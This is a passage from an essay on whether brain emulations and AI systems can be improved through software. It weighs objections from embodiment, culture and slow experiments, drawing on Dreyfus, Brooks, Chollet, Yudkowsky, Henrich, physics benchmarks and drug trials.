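Godfrey-Smith denies that the chips could do exactly the same job. Neurons change with use, exchange gases and depend on their own metabolism, so each replacement would slightly alter how the brain works. As more neurons were replaced, Joe's behaviour would change too, at least in its timing and its variation between occasions, but the argument depends on his behaviour staying the same. Seth cites the philosopher Rosa Cao's example of nitric oxide, which a silicon brain would have to detect in an infeasible number of places.

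Chalmers can accept some of this. He defends the principle that two systems with the same organisation have the same experiences. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that this principle would still be true if silicon could not have the necessary organisation and only neurons, glia and similar materials could.

The dispute is therefore again about how much detail a copy needs. Nitric oxide is a serious problem for a chip inside a living brain because the chip would need sensors for the real gas. A complete emulation would represent the gas as stored numbers. Sandberg and Bostrom thought a fairly coarse grid would be enough to simulate nitric oxide because it spreads so quickly and widely, though chemicals that stay near one synapse would need a finer grid. They seem to be right about nitric oxide, but nobody has shown that the same approach works for everything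 else in a brain.

### What the objection means for improvement

If the objection holds for capability, emulations will be hard to edit. In the extreme case, no description that engineers could scan and run would behave like the brain, so there would be no emulation to improve. More likely, a suitable level of description exists but includes a great deal of chemistry. The emulation would then need more computing power, and changing one neuron's firing could also disturb its chemistry, its later learning and its neighbours. Hanson's comparison of brains with tangled old software would become more persuasive.

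Even then, an emulation would be easier to edit than a living brain. A surgeon who stopped a neuron's protective spikes would let damage build up in the cell. In an emulation, an experimenter could stop the spikes and set the damage to zero, since the emulation stores both as numbers. Other neurons might depend on those spikes, so the experimenter would still have to test the change on a copy.

Even if the objection held for capability, it wouldn't affect AI systems designed as software. Their weights already run on any suitable chips, and developers have repeatedly improved them with new training and new programs. AI on mortal hardware would be an exception, because a company couldn't copy an improved model onto a thousand such devices. It would have to train each one separately, perhaps by distillation.

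If the objection is only about energy, owners can still improve digital minds through software, even though those minds may always use more power than brains.

If the objection holds only for consciousness, it doesn't refute the claim that software can improve a mind, whether emulated or artificial. An edited emulation could remember more and reason better without experiencing anything. That lack of experience would matter a great deal to anyone who hoped to go on living as an emulation, and it would weaken the moral case against deleting failed copies. Seth, however, suggests that consciousness may be useful, or even necessary, for some forms of intelligence. If he is right, an emulation without consciousness should do worse than the original person at some tasks, and experimenters could look for those tasks.

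## Whether intelligence depends on a body and on experience

Other critics argue that intelligence depends on having a body, on practical experience or on a surrounding culture, and that changing a mind's software would therefore achieve little by itself.

### Drivers, robots and kittens

The philosopher Dreyfus based this view on how people learn skills, which he described in five stages in *Intelligence without representation* (Dreyfus, 2002). A novice driver follows rules, such as changing into second gear at ten miles an hour. With practice, the driver begins to use the sound of the engine, and later learns which details matter. A proficient driver who approaches a wet bend too fast senses the danger at once but still has to decide whether to brake. An expert slows down without deciding to. Dreyfus thought chess was similar, because grandmasters still play very well at five to ten seconds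 a move, when they have almost no time to calculate.

Following the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, Dreyfus concluded that experience changes how a situation looks to experts and what it prompts them to do, and that they don't store a skill as rules or as an inner picture of the world. *Hubert Dreyfus on Practical and Embodied Intelligence* (2020) describes this account as part of a larger attempt to show that practical intelligence comes before every other kind. Webber (2002), in *Doing without representation*, replied that Dreyfus's examples rule out only representations made of concepts, so a driver's brain could still represent a bend in the road in some other form.

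The roboticist Rodney Brooks reached a similar view by building robots. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he described a robot controlled by simple layers. One layer kept the robot from hitting things, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. No layer held a complete model of the room, because the robot could look again. Brooks also argued from evolution, which took billions of years to produce insects, while people invented writing less than 5,000 years ago. He inferred that sensing and moving are the hard part and that reasoning is fairly simple once a creature can sense and move. A later review, *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, quotes Brooks's remark that critics often thought he rejected representation altogether.

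In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch argued that what a mind perceives depends on how its body can act, and that it doesn't passively record a world already divided into objects and properties. They cited an experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, who raised kittens in the dark and brought them into the light in pairs for a few hours a day. One kitten in each pair walked around in a harness, and its movements pulled a basket that carried the other. Both saw much the same things, but only the walking kittens learned to stretch out their paws towards an approaching surface and to avoid a drop. The carried kittens could do both after two days of moving freely in the light.

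People draw three claims from this work. The strong claim is that nothing can be intelligent without a body. The developmental claim is that a mind needs a body to become intelligent, though it might not need one afterwards. The weak claim is that a mind's performance depends partly on its tools and surroundings.

Only the strong claim would rule out improving a bodiless mind through software. If the developmental claim is true, a mind could learn a skill with one body, and engineers could then copy the result to other machines. Dreyfus's account suggests that they would copy the connection strengths of a neural network, which are parameters and therefore software. He thought simulated neural networks were a good model of skill because experience changes these strengths without storing any particular memory.

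### Physics problems without a body

AI models that learned mostly from text and images now do some of the hardest intellectual work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists, most of which would take a world expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web search and the ability to run programs, solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3. One problem was to find the size of the patterns that form as a fluid flows over a flat plate, and the model solved it without ever having felt water move. Chandra and colleagues also report that AI agents have solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

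A defender of the strong claim could reply that people with bodies wrote the text the models learned from. That is true, but it changes the claim from "an intelligent system needs a body" to "intelligence has to originate in bodies." The defender could also count a computer's connections to files and programs as a body, but then every useful computer has a body and the claim excludes almost nothing.

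The computer scientist Oren Etzioni had suggested something similar in *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks. He accepted that researchers may want to study complete agents in real environments, but argued that operating systems and databases are real environments too. An agent can act in them, see what happens and try again, and researchers can repeat experiments cheaply. Today's AI agents work in much this way when they write a program, run it and read the error messages.

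A chess program tests Dreyfus's example more directly. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network to choose moves without looking ahead. In fast online games against people, it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895. Dreyfus was apparently right that expert play doesn't require calculation at the board. But the network has no body, and it was trained on evaluations from Stockfish, a chess program that does calculate.

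The physics agents' weaknesses could lend some support to Dreyfus. Chandra and colleagues write that agents lack physicists' "taste" in problems and are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting question when one proves too hard. The agents had not made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Dreyfus thought that people become experts only through emotional involvement, when success elates them and they feel mistakes in the pit of the stomach. On this view, a machine with nothing at stake might never develop taste. A simpler explanation is that reinforcement learning helps less with choosing research problems, because no program can reliably grade the choice.

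### Whether a simulated body is enough

Dreyfus saw a more basic difficulty for neural networks. Any two things are alike in countless ways, so a network may learn similarities that people would never notice. He thought people generalise alike partly because they have similar bodies.

Networks sometimes generalise strangely. Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people named one of the two, they chose the shape 96 per cent of the time. A standard image network chose the shape only 22 per cent of the time and otherwise went by the texture. After the same kind of network was trained on pictures with scrambled textures, it chose the shape 81 per cent of the time. Changing the training data removed most of the gap between the network and people, without giving the network a body.

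Robots are a better test of the developmental claim, because a robot has to move. In 2023 Google DeepMind took a model trained on web text and images and trained it further on recordings of a robot arm. The resulting system, RT-2, succeeded at 62 per cent of tasks in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32 per cent for its predecessor. When asked for something it could use as a hammer, it picked up a rock. RT-2 could apply the physical skills in the robot recordings to many more objects, but it learned no new movements from the web data.

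Household chores were still hard for robots in late 2025. In that year's BEHAVIOR Challenge, programs controlled a simulated robot that had to do 50 chores, with about 200 human demonstrations of each to learn from. The winner scored 26 per cent, even with partial credit for unfinished work. Those results came about a year before the physics results, so the two can't be compared exactly. But the gap is very large, and Brooks and Dreyfus would have predicted its direction.

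A shortage of training data would produce the same gap. People have written an enormous amount of text but recorded far less data on the forces and movements involved in folding a shirt. If data are the main problem, practice with a simulated body should help. In 2021 Nikita Rudin and colleagues simulated thousands of four-legged robots at once on a single graphics chip. After about 20 minutes of training, the control program could walk the robots over uneven ground, and it also worked on a real robot. So a mind may need experience of a body to learn to walk, but both the body and the experience can be software. Simulation is less useful for tasks involving cloth or food, which are much harder to simulate accurately than legs on a hard floor.

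Machines can now handle driving, another of Dreyfus's examples. By the spring of 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis were giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week. They have wheels and sensors, so they don't refute the developmental claim, but they show that skilled coping doesn't require a living body. Google began the project in 2009 and didn't open a fully driverless service to the public until 2020.

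### Chollet's conveyor belt

In a 2017 essay, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that intelligence is situational. It depends on a particular body, upbringing, environment and set of problems, so nobody can raise an agent's intelligence indefinitely "merely by tuning its brain". Similarly, speeding up a factory's conveyor belt doesn't increase output if the other machines can't keep up. Chollet doubted that a human brain in the body of an octopus would survive more than a few days. He also pointed out that people with exceptionally high IQs don't have exceptional power over the world to match. He thought that opportunities limit most people more than their brains do.

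Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works). He agreed that a mind needs some experience of its situation, but denied that it must need a great deal. To illustrate this, he compared a brain's built-in expectations with a rule for predicting a coin. A rule that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance can never adapt to a different coin. Another rule estimates the chance as

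(heads seen + 1) / (throws seen + 2),

and starts as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails. It also begins at 73 per cent, but it can learn. If the coin actually lands heads 7 per cent of the time, the estimate falls to about 13 per cent after 1,000 throws and to under 8 per cent after 10,000. Nobody knows whether the part of the brain that controls movement is more like the fixed rule or the one that learns. Even if it is fixed, people could learn to steer an octopus-like robot with a set of controls, as they learn to drive cars.

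Yudkowsky responds to the evidence from people with high IQs by arguing that human brains differ very little. Suppose a complicated new mental ability needed ten genes, each present in half the population. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too few for evolution to build up the ability. Exceptional people therefore have much the same mental equipment as everyone else, and their careers can't show what a much larger change would do. This is a sound reason not to treat their careers as evidence against large gains, but it gives no reason to expect such gains.

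As direct evidence, Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It started with the rules and no human games, and in three days it was far better than any person. Go suits this method unusually well because a computer can simulate millions of games exactly and always determine who won, which is possible in few situations outside games.

Yudkowsky also guessed that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster but the computers for their experiments did not, progress might be 50 times as fast. Because his guess was far below a thousand, he accepted part of Chollet's point about the factory. Davidson and Houlden conceded even more when they later estimated an eightfold gain from 900 times as much thinking.

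The physics test by Chandra and colleagues allows a small comparison between improving a mind and improving its surroundings. They gave every agent the same kind of virtual machine and ran each one once with web search and once without.

| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
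| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

In these tests, web search changed the score by at most five problems, while the choice of model changed it by up to 28. In one case, the score went down with web search. Each agent took each test only once, so differences of a few problems may be chance, but the differences between models are too large for that.

Other surroundings matter more. GPT-4 Turbo got far better at fixing bugs, with no change to the model, when it was given the scaffold that let it search files and run code. Both physics tests let the agents run programs, so neither measures how much running programs helps. The weak claim is therefore true, but a scaffold is also software, so it gives engineers another way to improve a mind's performance.

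### Knowledge that belongs to a culture

Chollet wrote that most human intelligence is outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich made a fuller case for this in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). In one of his examples, three members of the Burke and Wills expedition were stranded in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people lived partly on nardoo, a fern that is poisonous unless prepared properly. The explorers made flour from it but left out some of the steps, and they grew steadily weaker while eating several pounds a day. Burke and Wills died, while the third man, John King, survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The explorers had normal brains but lacked a recipe that generations of people had worked out.

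Henrich also describes a comparison of apes with two-and-a-half-year-old children. The children did about as well as chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but were far better at learning from a demonstration. On this view, humans outdid other apes largely because they could copy and accumulate good ideas, which is another reason not to judge individual brains by what humanity has achieved.

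The argument is less of an obstacle to improving an AI model, because much of a culture can become part of the model's software. A physicist has to look up formulas that the best models can reproduce from memory. Chandra and colleagues infer this because most agents did only slightly worse without web search, even though many of the problems rely on published formulas that the agents were not given.

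However, written culture leaves things out. Henrich stresses that people often follow a good procedure without knowing why it works, and that they learn many skills by watching. A model trained on text can't learn a step that nobody has written down, or something that nobody yet knows.

### A trial that takes a year

Some facts take a long time to discover, however intelligent the researcher. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had given the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug it developed with AI. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Respiratory Therapy reports that the trial will enrol 320 patients in China, who will take either the drug or a placebo every day for 52 weeks. Doctors will measure the rate of decline in each patient's forced vital capacity, which is the amount of air a person can blow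 out after a deep breath.

AI has already shortened the earlier work. According to Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF*, the company takes an average of 13 months from starting a project to choosing a molecule for clinical testing, compared with an industry average of two and a half to four years. If the final trial and approval take another three years, software that chose the molecule instantly would shorten the combined time by only about a quarter. The saving over the whole process would be smaller still, because the drug must also go through earlier trials.

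Skipping the final trial would be dangerous because nobody can be sure before it whether a drug works. Another drug for the same disease, ziritaxestat, gave encouraging results in a small early trial, but when Maher and colleagues tested it in two large trials, it did not slow the decline in lung function over 52 weeks. Oldham describes a trial of a third drug, nerandomilast, in which both doses did slow the decline by week 52.

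Enrolling more patients can shorten a trial. Suppose patients normally lose 200 millilitres of lung capacity a year and a drug halves the loss. The treated and untreated groups will differ by 100 millilitres after a year but by less than 8 after four weeks. If measurements vary as much from person to person at four weeks as at a year, a four-week trial needs about 170 times as many patients to detect the difference equally well, or 54,000 instead of 320. It would still miss any benefit or harm that took months to appear.

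AI researchers Loosemore and Ben Goertzel thought slow experiments would probably not prevent an intelligence explosion. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore, 2011) gives their answers to Anders Sandberg's list of possible bottlenecks.

| Possible bottleneck | Their answer |
|---|---|
| Economic growth and investment | A working human-level AI would attract money whatever the state of the economy |
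| Slow experiments | More intelligent researchers would find faster ones |
| Complicated software | The AI could leave its software alone and move to faster hardware |
| Hardware requirements | A need for supercomputers would slow only the early stages |
| Bandwidth | Many research tasks can be done separately, and brain signals are slow enough to leave room for speed |
| Light-speed delays | Nerve signals are so slow that these delays would matter only after a large speed-up |

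Loosemore and Goertzel argue that companies complain about the cost and scarcity of researchers, not about how slowly experiments run. They think it would be a strange coincidence if science had run short of talent and also reached the limit on how fast experiments can go. Extra talent should then find quicker methods, perhaps running many tiny tests instead of slowly growing a silicon crystal. That is plausible for science as a whole, but a single project can face both limits at different times. A drug company may be short of good chemists while it designs a molecule, and then have to wait a year for patients' lungs to change. Loosemore and Goertzel allow for such cases, comparing them to pregnancy, which nine women can't complete in one month.

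Their answers also rely heavily on hardware. They consider deeper thinking harder to achieve than faster thinking, so they turn to faster machines wherever software might prove too difficult. But developing faster chips requires physical experiments, while testing a new algorithm requires only computers. Slow experiments therefore hinder improvements to a mind's hardware more than improvements to its software. They also limit what an improved mind can achieve in fields such as medicine, even if the mind itself keeps improving.

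### A body for an emulation

An emulated brain would need a body of some kind, because its learning, habits and expectations developed in one. Evidence from people suggests the body wouldn't have to do much. Adults with almost total paralysis can still reason, remember and write books. Losing sensation is harder to bear. In the early 1950s, psychologists at McGill University paid students to lie in a small room wearing translucent goggles and padded cuffs. Most gave up within a few days, many hallucinated, and they did worse on simple reasoning problems. An emulation with no sensory input might do badly even if it copied the brain perfectly.

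A virtual body and world would supply the input, much as the simulated fly's body does on a smaller scale. The signals would need little computing power. About 2 million nerve fibres run from the eyes to the brain. A program that updated each one 1,000 times a second, using 1,000 operations per update, would need 2 × 10^12 FLOP per second. A level 4 emulation of the brain needs 500,000 times as much. Touch, hearing, muscles, hormones and the virtual world would add to the total, but the brain would probably still account for most of the computation.

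The body would also be software, so its owner could change it. An emulation could have sharper eyesight or no back pain without any edits to its brain. Dreyfus's account of skill suggests a limit, because an expert's responses fit a particular body. An emulated pianist with longer fingers might play badly until the brain adjusted.

Practice in a virtual world can run as fast as the emulation does. At a thousand times human speed, the pianist could get a thousand hours of practice in one real hour. Events outside the computer would not speed up, so an emulation waiting for the results of a 52-week drug trial would experience the wait as a thousand years.
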